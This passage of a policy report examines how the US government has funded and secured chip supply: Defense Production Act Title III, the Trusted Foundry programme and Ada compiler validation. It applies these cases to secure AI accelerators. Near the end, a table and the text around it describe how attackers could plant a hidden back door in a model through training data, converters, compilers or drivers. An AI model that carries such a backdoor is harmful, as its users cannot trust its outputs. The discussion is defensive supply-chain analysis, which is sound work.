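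Title III supported American makers of gallium arsenide wafers alongside MIMIC, and mobile phones later gave them a large commercial market. But commercial customers had no reason to pay extra for wafers from an American factory, and some production left the country. AXT, a Californian company and one of the main American makers, moved its wafer manufacturing to China in the following decade.

The beryllium project had a better outcome. This light, stiff metal is used in guidance systems, satellites and aircraft sensors, where few materials can replace it. In October 2009 Congress raised the Title III ceiling for high-purity beryllium to $85 million, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. The programme shared the cost of a new plant in Ohio with the country's only producer, now called Materion, and the plant has continued to make the metal. The plant had advantages over a chip factory because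 beryllium does not become obsolete every two years and weapons makers have few other places to buy it.

Radiation-hardened chips are the closest Title III precedent for secure accelerators. They keep working in space or near a nuclear explosion, where ordinary chips fail, and few commercial customers need them. In December 2002 Congress let the president spend up to $106 million under section 303 to address a shortfall in their supply. A year later it raised the ceiling to $200 million and told the defence department to report on the state of the industry, including any plans to use suppliers beyond those already under contract.

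More than two decades later, the department is still funding this work. On 2 July 2026 it gave BAE Systems $16 million to "reestablish" a service through which customers can design and order radiation-hardened chips on a 45-nanometre process, according to a Department of War announcement (2026). An official said the money would spare weapons programmes from having to redesign and requalify their systems. That is a sensible reason for the award, since redesigning a satellite's electronics can easily cost more than $16 million. The word "reestablish" suggests that the service had lapsed or was about to. The department expects it to be "self-sustaining" once it is running again.

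The 45-nanometre process is also many generations behind those used for AI accelerators. Missiles and satellites can use old chips for decades, so Title III can keep an old production line running with occasional modest payments. An accelerator line would need new equipment every few years to remain useful. If radiation-hardened chip production has needed repeated support even with stable technology, secure accelerator production would probably need larger and more frequent support.

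These are only a few cases, and other things changed at the same time, but they suggest that a factory survives the end of its subsidy when its customers cannot buy from anyone else. The commercial market alone did not sustain domestic production of gallium arsenide wafers, because commercial customers were free to buy abroad.

### Where the money goes now

The BAE payment was one of five Title III investments that the responsible office had made since the 2026 fiscal year began in October 2025. They totalled $102.6 million, an average of about $20 million each. For 2027, the administration has requested $30.4 billion for the programme, 98 percent of it "mandatory" money that Congress would have to approve outside the annual appropriations bills.

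The largest items are chemicals for munitions ($6.8 billion), strategic and critical materials ($6.4 billion) and missile production ($5.6 billion). Microelectronics would get just under 6 percent. The department says these figures are estimates that may change.

Congress will probably not provide anything like this amount. The money depends on budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the House Appropriations Committee called this way of funding defence "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate's appropriators want to move nearly $69 billion of the administration's mandatory requests into ordinary spending. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, so Republicans would have to pass the package before Democrats take control in January. Legal 500's *The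 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the whole defence budget's future as uncertain. The $552.8 million in the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), less than 2 percent of the request, is a safer guide to what Title III will receive.

Title III does not appear to have paid for an AI accelerator. The budget lists the department's chip investments as radiation-hardened electronics, advanced packaging and "other electronics areas." The last phrase is vague enough to include accelerators, and a packaging project could help accelerator makers indirectly. The administration's largest planned sum for AI hardware is outside Title III. The same reconciliation package includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, more than the entire Title III request.

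Energy projects have taken a large share of the money Congress provided. The budget law of July 2025 gave the Act $1 billion without specifying a purpose. In April 2026 the defence department planned to spend $900 million of this on missiles and munitions and $100 million on chemicals. By October the Energy Department was drawing on the same money, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported. It had set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California. It also offered up to $50 million for electricity transmission in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

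Those commitments total up to $592 million, nearly six times what the defence department's office had invested in its five projects. Most are upper limits, so the final payments may be smaller. A secure chip project competes for funds with any industry that a president considers essential to defence.

### Critics and defenders

Critics say the word "defence" no longer limits how the Act is used. Grabow (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidise industries they favour. Republicans made a similar complaint when Biden used Title III for clean energy technology.

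Congress is partly to blame for how broadly the Act defines national defence. The Act itself counts energy production as national defence, so support for a gas pipeline does not obviously abuse the wording. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003, in the same law that raised the ceiling for radiation-hardened chips. The bill now before the House would add public health emergencies.

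The R Street Institute's *What's the Defense Production Act and Why Do We Care* goes further and compares the Act's economics with the Soviet Union's. This is overstated as a criticism of Title III, because Congress dropped the power to control prices and wages in 1953 and no company has to accept a Title III subsidy. R Street's complaint that politicians use the Act instead of addressing the causes of a shortage is more relevant here. If chipmakers avoid defence work because of slow procurement and security rules, as the National Academies committee found, subsidising one factory does not change those rules.

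The energy projects gave critics evidence that politics affects who gets the money. Roll Call noted that officials announced the pipeline grant with Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman in a close race. John McGuire, another Republican with a potentially difficult race, attended the announcement for the transmission project. Vice President JD Vance promised support for a Texas oil refinery while campaigning for the state's Republican Senate candidate. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that officials chose the projects for electoral reasons. The administration had promoted coal and gas since taking office, and the pipeline was already central to its energy plans. If the government had to publish how it ranked competing projects, such suspicions would be easier to test.

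Supporters of the Act mostly want the government to run it better. Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser, argues in *Rebooting Defense Production Act* that the defence department's offices for the Act are often understaffed and cannot judge many of the projects that companies propose. Cecire (2025) found that governments had increasingly used the Act as a tool of industrial policy, but inconsistently and with uneven coordination. Both complaints matter for secure accelerators. A secure packaging line is harder to assess than a castings plant, whose output an official can count, because the official has to decide whether the line's guards, inspections and key-loading procedures would defeat a capable spy. Very few people can do that.

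Joel Dodge of Vanderbilt University, one of the Act's strongest advocates, wants to turn the government's committee on the Act into a proper planning body. According to Vanderbilt's *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act*, he has also proposed that the executive branch use the Act to acquire semiconductors for a public cloud, a government-provided computing service. This is the closest the debate comes to using the Act for AI hardware. It would give the government computing capacity, but buying existing chips would not make them more secure.

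Defenders also have a good argument about speed. Pandemic aid would have arrived far too late if the president had needed a separate act of Congress for each shortage that took more than $50 million to address. Congress accepted this in 2020, when it suspended the requirement for two years. The argument is much weaker for an accelerator line that takes years to build, and Congress could reasonably insist on a vote. However, a small project with no powerful sponsor may wait a long time for that vote.

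### The bill to change Title III

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would rewrite these terms. A group led by Republican Warren Davidson and Democrat Joyce Beatty introduced the bill, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. The Senate had no matching bill as of mid-August.

The bill would raise the $50 million threshold to $100 million and require only written notice to Congress above it, even for section 303, but in exchange it would abolish the waivers. A member of the government's committee on the Act, in consultation with the committee's executive director, would make the section 303 findings that the president now makes. The treasury secretary would take over the fund from the defence secretary, and the cap on carried-over money would rise to $2 billion.

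The $400 million packaging line would then need neither an act of Congress nor a presidential waiver. Officials would have to make the findings properly, because nobody could waive them. The higher cap would also make it easier to pay in stages, since an uncommitted $300 million would take up 15 percent of the allowance instead of 40 percent.

The bill would also make a secure packaging line harder to sustain. It would limit subsidy payments to one year, with renewals of up to 180 days if the president justified them to Congress, while such a line might need operating support for a decade. Purchase commitments would fit the project better. As introduced, the House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would also require agencies spending Defense Production Act money on software to choose ordinary commercial products, unless none met the requirements or using them was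 impracticable or less cost-effective. An accredited machine-learning toolchain might well need that exception.

H.R. 7688 would also regulate equity stakes. Section 303 does not explicitly mention buying shares, but the defence department relied on it for the MP Materials deal, which made the department the company's largest shareholder. The bill would bar the government from using the Act to acquire shares if it would then own 15 percent or more of a company. The government could invest only if the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms, and would have to sell the shares when that became commercially feasible. In June, a Senate defence panel proposed its own limits on the department's investments, including an oversight board, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

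These limits would protect taxpayers from open-ended ownership. They could also reduce the influence that a large stake might give the government over who else buys the company or sees its designs, which is one of the few advantages of equity for a secure factory.

Most of the Act's powers, including Title III, expire on a date set in Title VII unless Congress renews them. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times since 1950. They lapsed in October 2025, and in November Congress extended them to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December it extended them again, to 30 September 2026.

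Congress extended the powers again before that deadline, but only to 11 December 2026. The text that the Senate Appropriations Committee published as *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contained the new date, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the powers that the final law extended. Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). In late October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed another short extension among the likely outcomes. H.R. 7688 would extend the powers to September 2031.

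Because of the short extensions, a company deciding whether to build a factory would have faced four different expiry dates for the law behind its subsidy between September 2025 and December 2026. The September law also barred defence funds from starting new production or raising production rates above 2026 levels, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). That restriction could delay a new packaging line even while Title III remains in force, depending on how lawyers classify the project.

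### The Office of Strategic Capital

The defence department can also finance factories through the Office of Strategic Capital, which it set up in 2022 to attract private investment into technologies that matter for defence. The office does this largely by lending. The House bill for 2027 would give it $216 million, which would support $2.16 billion of loans. Congress has to set aside only the expected cost of the loans, because the government expects borrowers to repay most of the money.

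At that ratio, a $400 million loan for the packaging line would use about $40 million of appropriations, a tenth of what a Title III grant would need. The loan would fit within the office's proposed budget, but the grant would take up most of Title III's. The actual ratio would depend on the loan's risk, and a line with one small government customer is a riskier borrower than a line with many commercial customers.

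The office's loans therefore suit a company that already has a commercial packaging business and wants to add a guarded section, because its commercial sales could repay the loan. A company planning to make only secure accelerators would still face the charge of about $5,200 a chip, and would probably need a government purchase commitment before it could safely borrow.

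## The Trusted Foundry programme

The Trusted Foundry programme, which began in 2004, pays for guarded access to an existing factory that commercial customers keep busy, whereas Title III pays companies to build production lines. The American government had earlier tried owning a chip factory, which it built in 1990 at Fort Meade, Maryland, for the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency. That worked for a while, but upgrades became increasingly expensive and the factory eventually closed, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

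In October 2003, with chipmaking moving abroad, the defence department adopted a strategy that made trust a minimum requirement for its chips. Guidance in January 2004 began a policy of using only trusted foundries for custom chips in the most critical systems, according to *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program* (2011), a page from DAU, the department's university for procurement staff.

### What the IBM contract bought

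IBM was the only US-based company that could make leading-edge chips on these terms, so it got the contract without a competition. The ten-year contract covered factories in Essex Junction, Vermont, and East Fishkill, New York. A second ten-year contract began in 2014. It came up for renewal every year, when either side could leave, according to *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018), a study by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank.

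Executives and workers at a factory in the programme undergo background checks and get security clearances. Defence wafers may share a production line with commercial ones, but the company carries out certain steps of the defence work separately. The government therefore paid for security and access to production, but did not have to buy the machines or develop the next process node, which IBM needed for its other customers anyway.

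The NSA set up the Trusted Access Program Office to manage the IBM contract and open it to the whole government. The office now belongs to the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a defence department organisation in California with about 200 staff. Chesebrough (2023) reports in *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* that the office negotiates prices for its customers' combined demand, guarantees access for projects of any size, and buys licences for circuit blocks that many projects need. Chesebrough works for a contractor that promotes the programme, but these claims concern contract terms and are easy to check.

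An order starts with the process design kit, the set of rules and models for designing chips for a particular factory. The customer's engineers design the chip and hand over a layout file. Several customers' layouts can share one set of masks on a multi-project wafer. The customer usually receives loose chips from a shared wafer, or whole wafers from a dedicated run, before anyone has tested whether the circuits work, according to the Trusted Access Program Office's *Foundry Flow*.

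If a set of masks costs $5 million, ten projects that share it pay $500,000 each. The masks for the most advanced machines can print an area of just under 900 square millimetres, enough for ten designs of 80 square millimetres. Nvidia's large accelerator chips measure about 800 square millimetres, so a customer with a chip that size would pay the whole $5 million.

### What accreditation covers

In 2006 the department began to admit companies with older technologies, and DMEA finalised the criteria for accrediting them. Accredited companies other than IBM did not get a yearly contract with guaranteed business and could only use their status to bid for government work.

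DMEA assesses the people and processes behind a chip. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2024) lists the criteria: security clearances for the site and its staff, systems for managing quality and design changes, a documented chain of custody, process controls, and internal and external audits. Chain of custody means the supplier logs who handled the materials at each point and keeps the materials in somebody's line of sight. A supplier must also be able to prevent tampering, protect the design from reverse engineering and keep supplying the part without foreseeable interruption.

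Each accreditation has a category and a scope. The category sets how strictly the supplier must guard the site, and Category 1A is the strictest. Semiconductor Engineering describes Category 2 as a designation for sites with integrity measures but without full "Trusted Foundry" status. The scope lists the production steps the supplier is accredited to perform, which may be only a few.

| Step | What the supplier does | What a dishonest supplier could do |
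|---|---|---|
| Design | Turns a specification into a circuit layout | Add a hidden circuit, or leak the design |
| Aggregation | Combines several customers' layouts on one wafer | Alter or copy a layout before manufacture |
| Mask making | Makes the stencils that print the circuit | Change the pattern on every chip |
| Foundry | Manufactures the wafers | Alter the circuit or make extra copies |
| Post-processing | Does further work on finished wafers | Swap or damage wafers |
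| Packaging and assembly | Encloses the chip and connects it | Substitute another chip |
| Test | Checks that the chip works | Pass bad chips, or leak keys |
| Broker | Arranges the other steps for a customer | Send work to an unvetted company |

A weapons programme that wants a trusted chip needs an accredited supplier for every step, or an accredited broker to arrange them. Coverage on the Trusted Foundry Program list is uneven. Two General Dynamics sites were accredited only for design and brokering, while DMEA itself was listed as a broker, designer, foundry, packager and tester. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, was first accredited for design and later for its foundry, at Category 1A. SkyWater, a small American foundry, has a Category 1A factory in Minnesota and now a Category 1A advanced packaging site in Florida, according to Defense and Munitions' *SkyWater Technology*.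 Of the accredited sites, the Florida one comes closest to providing the packaging an AI accelerator needs after its chips are made.

A Defense Department instruction from November 2012 requires some customers to use accredited companies. The rule covers chips designed, manufactured or tailored for a specific military use, according to the Trusted Access Program Office's *Trusted Supplier Program*. It does not cover ordinary commercial chips, which make up most of the chips in American weapons. A programme office could buy a standard Nvidia accelerator from Taiwan without breaking the rule, but would need accredited suppliers for a custom missile accelerator. The rule therefore raises the cost of the chips that already have the smallest production runs.

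Some designers avoid the problem with field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic the customer sets after manufacture. Xilinx had its chips made in Taiwan and argued that this was safe because the factory never saw the military design. Withholding the design protects it, but does not protect the underlying chip.

Compliance is also looser than the rule's wording suggests. The rule binds the department but not its contractors, so each programme office has to write it into its contracts. The National Academies' workshop summary *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) records an industry speaker saying that many officials did not know what the rule required, and another participant complaining of lax enforcement.

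### Dependence on one factory

GAO counted 64 accredited suppliers in August 2014, of which 16, including IBM, could manufacture chips. By September 2023 the number of suppliers had grown to 83, but there were still 16 foundries. Many of the foundries are the only accredited source of what they make.

GAO audited the programme in April 2015 and gave Congress a public summary that October. It found that contractors made little use of accredited suppliers other than IBM, mainly because those suppliers lacked the technology. The Defense Department's strategy dealt with two risks, malicious changes to a chip and leaks of secret information, but included no plan for losing IBM as a supplier. The Defense Science Board had warned ten years earlier that the department had no overall vision of the chips it would need and dealt with supply problems only as they came up.

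IBM announced in October 2014 that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by Abu Dhabi's investment company Mubadala. The sale closed in July 2015 after a national security review. GlobalFoundries put the trusted factories in a separate American subsidiary with a special security agreement, and the Defense Department transferred IBM's contract to it. GAO had considered other accredited suppliers, unaccredited American foundries and foreign foundries, and concluded that none could replace IBM's services in the near term.

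The new owner had weaker finances. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies reported in 2018 that GlobalFoundries had not made a profit since its founding in 2009 and that the Trusted Foundry contract brought in less than 2 percent of its revenue. In August 2018 the company stopped developing its 7-nanometre process because research costs were rising and few customers needed such chips. At that time its 14-nanometre line in Malta, New York, had only Category 2 status, and no other accredited foundry offered a process smaller than 90 nanometres.

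Paying for access gave the government no say over the factory's investments. The Potomac Institute also feared that GlobalFoundries would drop the contract at one of the yearly renewals, but the company did not.

In September 2023 the Department of Defense and GlobalFoundries signed their third ten-year contract. It has a ceiling of $3.1 billion, or an average of $310 million a year, and the first award was $17.3 million, about half of one percent of the total, according to GlobalFoundries (2023). The ceiling limits what the department may order but does not oblige it to order anything close to that amount, so for a company deciding whether to build a new production line, the contract is worth far less than a purchase commitment of the same size. The department paid separately for some production through a $117 million agreement in 2022 for 45-nanometre chips from Malta, New York.

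### Twelve nanometres

In 2023 DMEA raised the Malta factory to Category 1A, which brought the company's 12-nanometre process into the programme. Semiconductor Digest reported that DMEA's director called it the most advanced node for custom chips from any accredited supplier. DMEA does not appear to have announced a newer one since. The National Academies committee noted in 2024 that access to the 12-nanometre line had so far been quite limited.

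Nvidia launched the V100 accelerator in 2017 on a 12-nanometre TSMC process. It moved to 7 nanometres in 2020 and to a 5-nanometre-family process in 2022, and its newest accelerators use 3 nanometres. The V100 had about 21 billion transistors, while the H100, from 2022, had 80 billion on a chip of almost the same size. A designer using the accredited line today would start with the transistor density of 2017 and could not make up the difference with better circuits alone.

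Older nodes are still adequate for many military uses. Michael Fritze of the Potomac Institute told Semiconductor Engineering in 2018 that most weapons contained mature parts and that the halt at 7 nanometres was not an immediate crisis, but that new AI hardware would need better access. A 12-nanometre chip may recognise targets well enough in a drone, though it would drain the battery somewhat faster. A data centre that trains large models on such chips would need several times as much silicon as its competitors and far more electricity.

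Two recent developments could narrow the gap. In July 2026, Intel completed a defence programme in which military contractors designed and tested prototypes on 18A, its newest process (nominally 1.8 nanometres). Intel describes this as a path to Secure Enclave, its separate government-funded programme for making military chips, but its announcement does not mention DMEA accreditation. In October 2026, GlobalFoundries agreed to make interposers, the silicon wiring layers in TSMC's AI chip packaging, at its Malta factory. GlobalFoundries (2026) expects volume production to start in the first half of 2028. An accredited site would then make a part of commercial accelerators, but not the processor, and the agreement does not require it to handle those parts under Category 1A rules.

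### Why accreditation pays poorly

The National Academies committee found that companies put significant effort into meeting the department's requirements, but that its orders are often too small to give them the return they need to stay in the programme. Only about 2 percent of the chips the department uses come from accredited suppliers. Microsemi (2015), a chipmaker with military customers, estimated the whole market for trusted and export-controlled defence chips at about $150 million. An equal split among the 64 suppliers at the time would have given each $2.3 million, which would hardly cover the cost of a separate secure workflow. The split was surely unequal, so many suppliers must have earned much less.

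Some companies are happier with the arrangement. SkyWater's president said in 2018 that trusted status helped it win government work and improved its habits with other customers, and a manager at the mask maker Photronics called defence business a worthwhile opportunity. Both had an interest in sounding positive, but accreditation is probably worthwhile for small specialised manufacturers, since a few million dollars of defence orders is significant to them, though not to a company that could make a modern accelerator.

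The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), part of the Defense Department, runs a small foundry for old chip types. According to an inspector general's audit, it spent $32.4 million maintaining the foundry between January 2014 and July 2019 and produced five batches of wafers, which works out to about $6.5 million a batch. The National Academies committee thought the price might be reasonable if the chips kept an important old weapon working.

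### Testing chips from unguarded factories

In May 2020 a senior research official in the department said that the trusted supplier method of buying custom chips had failed. The official wanted to buy from ordinary commercial factories and require evidence that each chip was sound, an approach the department calls quantifiable assurance. Commercial chipmakers already measure their wafers constantly because faults cost them money, and independent analysts would check those records for signs of tampering. The approach would give the department access to the newest factories, because companies would not have to get security clearances for their workers or separate their production lines.

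The National Academies committee used a satellite navigation chip to show the drawbacks of the existing rules. The air force needed a custom chip for a jam-resistant version of GPS, a billion-dollar project. Engineers designed the chip quickly, but officials then spent years on the paperwork to justify using one of two American suppliers, neither of which had the most advanced process available.

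The replacement has been slow too. Congress ordered the department to set security standards for its chip supply by January 2021 and to apply them to purchases from January 2023. The inspector general found in 2022 that the move to evidence-based assurance was behind schedule because of staffing difficulties, the pandemic and turnover among key people. The National Academies committee put the delay at three years. In 2023 the air force's chief scientist led an independent study with 27 experts, which recommended using evidence-based assurance alongside trusted foundries.

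How far evidence can replace guards depends on what inspection can find. At the 2016 workshop, a navy specialist described techniques ranging from simple visual checks to taking a chip apart under an electron microscope. They can expose relabelled parts, crude copies and, with enough work, extra circuitry, but the thorough ones are slow and expensive. The inspector needs long training, the intended design and a chip known to be genuine, called a "golden unit", for comparison. Some tests also reject genuine chips, because chips from the same factory differ slightly.

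If an unguarded factory makes every copy of a custom accelerator, nobody has a known genuine chip to use as the golden unit. An inspector would have to take several chips apart and compare them with the layout file. This would show whether the factory followed the file, but not whether a designer had hidden a circuit in it. The look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found could also hide a factory's changes from the microscope. Processors are especially hard to check because they are so complex.

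The number of chips an inspector must destroy depends on the attack. If a fraction f of the chips in a batch is bad and the inspector takes apart n of them, the chance of finding at least one bad chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n, assuming the inspector recognises it. If an attacker has changed the masks, every chip is bad (f = 1) and taking apart one is enough. If an attacker has swapped one chip in a hundred during packaging, taking apart 50 chips gives a 39 percent chance of finding a bad one, and reaching 95 percent requires about 300. At $30,000 per accelerator, the inspector would destroy $9 million of hardware for each batch. Guarding the packaging site would probably cost less, at least for a buyer with many small batches.

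Tests are even less useful against theft, because a finished chip carries no sign of whether someone copied its design during manufacture. A classified circuit therefore needs a guarded factory, whatever its process node. The case for a guarded factory is weaker for commercial accelerators, because the designer and TSMC already have the layout and a government buyer mainly needs to know that nobody altered the chip. For that purpose, evidence from a modern factory may be more useful than guards at an old one, provided the modern factory lets outsiders see its records.

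Engineers have proposed split fabrication, in which a commercial foundry makes the transistors and a guarded site adds the upper wiring, so the foundry never has the complete circuit design. The Potomac Institute recommended this in 2018, with a government-owned site for the wiring, saying it would cost less than a full government foundry and work with any commercial supplier. However, the commercial foundry would have to share sensitive process data, and DMEA's own wiring facility could handle only 90 nanometres at the time. Engineers have also proposed dividing a system among several chips and joining them in the United States, so that workers at any one factory don't know what the whole system does.

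The department has kept both methods. The Department of Defense instruction *DoDI 5200.50* (June 2025) allows programmes to get trusted chips from accredited suppliers or through long-term contracts that DMEA signs for the whole department, and tells DMEA to set criteria for evidence-based assurance. A programme that wants an accelerator made on a process newer than 12 nanometres has to use one of these contracts, with a factory that DMEA has not accredited, and needs evidence that DMEA is willing to accept.

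## Accredited software toolchains, from Ada to machine learning

Even a chip from a guarded factory runs whatever instructions a compiler produces from the code people write. In 1984, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described how a doctored compiler could put a back door into a program and pass the same trick on to the next version of itself, leaving no trace in the source code of either. Remote attestation would not reveal the back door, because it shows which program a chip is running but not whether the compiler translated it faithfully.

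The US defence department has certified compilers before. It paid for the development of the programming language Ada, tested compilers for it, and required its programmers to use the language until 1997.

### One language for the whole department

In the mid-1970s the Defense Department's systems used more than 300 programming languages or versions of them, according to GAO's *Programming Language* (1989), and each needed its own tools and trained staff. The department hired four companies in 1977 to produce competing designs for a single replacement. In 1979 it chose the design from Jean Ichbiah's team at Cii-Honeywell Bull, which became Ada. Ada's features help a compiler catch mistakes before a program runs, which is especially important in weapons.

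In 1983 the department made Ada the language for new mission-critical software, and in 1987 it extended the rule to nearly all its software. A project needed a waiver to use another language, and had to show that the alternative would cost less over the software's life. Congress also wrote an Ada requirement into law, as GAO's *Programming Language* (1991) records.

Ada also received push funding. The Ada Joint Program Office, which managed the language, got $59.7 million between 1982 and 1988. The armed services put about $190 million, some of which may have come through the office, into 23 projects to study Ada, demonstrate it or build tools for it. The army spent $32.6 million on more than 70 tools intended for a new family of battlefield computers. It cancelled the computers in 1984, ended the tools project in 1986 and gave the code away.

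The navy's case is closer to that of a secure accelerator. Its ships and aircraft used custom-built computers that nobody else bought, so no private company wrote Ada compilers for them and the navy had to develop its own. It expected the project to cost $79.7 million, including about $16 million for improvements to the computers. A government that orders its own accelerator design will probably have to pay for the compiler too, for the same reason.

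### How compiler validation worked

Defence regulations allowed only validated Ada compilers. To be validated, a compiler had to pass a fixed suite of test programs, which had more than 3,000 tests by 1989. Some were correct programs that had to compile and give the right result. Others contained deliberate errors, and the compiler had to reject them.

The vendor first ran the suite on its own premises and sent the results to an official test facility. By 1987 there were five such facilities, two in the United States and one each in Britain, France and West Germany. Analysts checked the results and dealt with any tests the vendor disputed. They then visited the vendor and watched the suite run again, partly to make sure the compiler being tested was the one the vendor claimed to be validating. A compiler that passed every applicable test got a certificate, which the vendor had to renew each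 year.

Each certificate covered one version of a compiler on one type of computer. The Ada Joint Program Office's *Ada Validation Certificate* (1997) for the Irvine Compiler Corporation covered version 8.1.5 of the company's compiler, running on a custom PC under a particular release of Linux, and expired after nine months.

The fee for validating an Ada compiler was modest. In the online discussion *Ada certification cost* (Neal, 1985), Donn Milton of the compiler company Verdix put it at about $15,000. In *Ada Core Technologies and Ada95 Standards* (1996), Robert Dewar, who sold support for an Ada compiler and knew the cost first-hand, gave a figure of around $20,000 for the witnessed tests. Neither figure includes the vendor's own work to get a compiler through the test suite, which Dewar described as considerable.

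Staff time was the tighter constraint. *Ada Validation Workload* (Hook and Lehman, 1988), a study for the programme office, found that each project took 150 to 350 analyst hours. The facilities completed 122 validations under the version of the suite that expired in May 1987, and did nearly three-quarters of the work between March and June, because vendors gained nothing by coming early. Of 43 renewals, 18 came after the old certificate lapsed. The three busiest facilities could handle about 22 projects a month but faced 82 validations in the last quarter, though some of those shared a visit. Hook and Lehman suggested dating each new certificate from the expiry of the old one, so that vendors would no longer gain extra time by delaying.

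A certificate showed only that a compiler followed the language standard. SofTech, a contractor that planned the suite, warned at the outset that the tests were not a complete acceptance test. They did not measure the speed of the compiler or the speed and size of the programs it produced, and on a weapon's small computer a slow program can be as useless as a wrong one. Dewar sorted his customers' complaints into eight groups, including poor speed, confusing error messages and missing links to other software. The suite addressed two of them, wrong code and crashes or false error messages. He thought procurement officers had wrongly hoped a certificate would spare them the work of choosing a compiler.

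The suite also gave no protection against sabotage. Every vendor had a copy of the tests, so a dishonest vendor could have built a back door with a trigger that none of the tests contained.

### Why the requirement ended

By the mid-1990s the department owned about 50 million lines of Ada in its weapon systems, and it asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, whether the rule still made sense. The council's review, *Ada and Beyond* (1997), found that production-quality Ada compilers appeared only several years after the language's debut in 1980, and even those were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. C compilers were easier to write and sold in larger numbers, so a new processor usually had a C compiler first and an Ada compiler last.

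Meanwhile, the commercial software market had outgrown the department's. When Ada began, most software was custom-written. By the 1990s a project could buy its database, networking and display software, and suppliers generally provided C interfaces. Ada interfaces often came months or years later and cost more. One estimate put Ada's share of American computer applications at 2 percent.

The waiver system failed as well. Officials had granted only 31 waivers since 1992, yet in 1994 about a quarter of the department's mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages was in C or C++, which were not on its approved list. Many project managers ignored the rule. Others feared a waiver request would look bad and used Ada where it was a poor choice. The committee thought the officials in charge could not have judged the technical merits of all the requests if everyone had complied.

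The National Research Council recommended that the department keep requiring Ada for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare, drop the requirement elsewhere, and spend about $15 million a year on the language. If the department would not spend the money, the council said, it should drop the requirement altogether. The council proposed spending $8 million of the annual sum on tools, $1.5 million on teaching and only $400,000 on maintaining the validation suite.

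The evidence behind this advice was thin. GAO had complained in 1989 that the department had no project designed to measure whether Ada saved money, and eight years later the committee still had to rely on incomplete data, anecdotes and expert judgement. Two of its members came from companies that sold Ada products. But the warning about upkeep did not depend on Ada being better than other languages, because the old code needed working compilers even if the next weapon used a different language.

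The department chose the cheaper alternative. In 1997 Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible, ended the requirement for both weapons and office systems. The 1998 budget had no money for the Ada Joint Program Office, which cost about $4 million a year. The office closed in September 1998, according to Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998), and an association of compiler vendors took over validation. John Hamilton, a former head of the office, doubted that vendors were equipped to settle disputes about each other's compilers. But Keller, a trade journalist, reported that the marketing chief at Rational, one of the two largest Ada suppliers, thought the change might reduce engineers' hostility to the language.

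Validation was the cheapest part of the Ada effort, and it continued after the mandate to use the language ended. The committee blamed Ada's weak position on late compilers, high prices, low sales and the clumsy mandate, not on the validation tests.

### From trained model to chip

Validation suited Ada because a written standard defined what each statement meant, so a test could have a right answer. A trained model goes through more tools before it runs on a chip, and their behavior is less precisely defined.

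| Step | What happens | What can differ by accident | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A framework adjusts the model's weights over many passes through the data. | Two runs on the same data can end with different weights. | The data or code, to teach the model a hidden response |
| Export | A converter rewrites the model as a graph, a list of standard operations and the links between them. | The converter may substitute an operation that behaves slightly differently. | The weights, or the operations in the graph |
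| Compilation | A compiler merges and reorders operations and may store numbers less precisely. | Rounding changes, and a faulty shortcut can give wrong results. | The compiled program, while the graph stays clean |
| Libraries | Ready-made routines do the heavy arithmetic. | A new version may calculate in a different order. | A routine that many models share |
| Driver and chip | The driver loads the program and the chip runs it. | Two generations of chip may round differently. | The driver, or the chip's own built-in software |

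Some of these differences are unavoidable. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can affect the answer. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but if the compiler does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. Accelerators split long sums among thousands of small processors, and a compiler that changes the split changes the rounding. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change the outcome of a close decision.

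Engineers compare the original and compiled models on the same inputs and accept small differences. If the compiled model goes badly wrong on one input in 100,000, running 300,000 random inputs gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such failure. This testing catches accidental errors but not a back door with a hidden trigger.

Many developers export models in ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange, a shared file format that lets a model trained in one framework run in another. Its maintainers promise safe reading of untrusted files, meaning that a malicious file should not corrupt the computer's memory, but they describe the tool that checks whether a model is valid as "best-effort" (ONNX, 2026). An earlier draft from ONNX leaves out the separate programs that run the models. That boundary is reasonable for a volunteer-friendly software project, but someone accrediting a toolchain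 would have to cover what it excludes.

### Tool qualification in aviation

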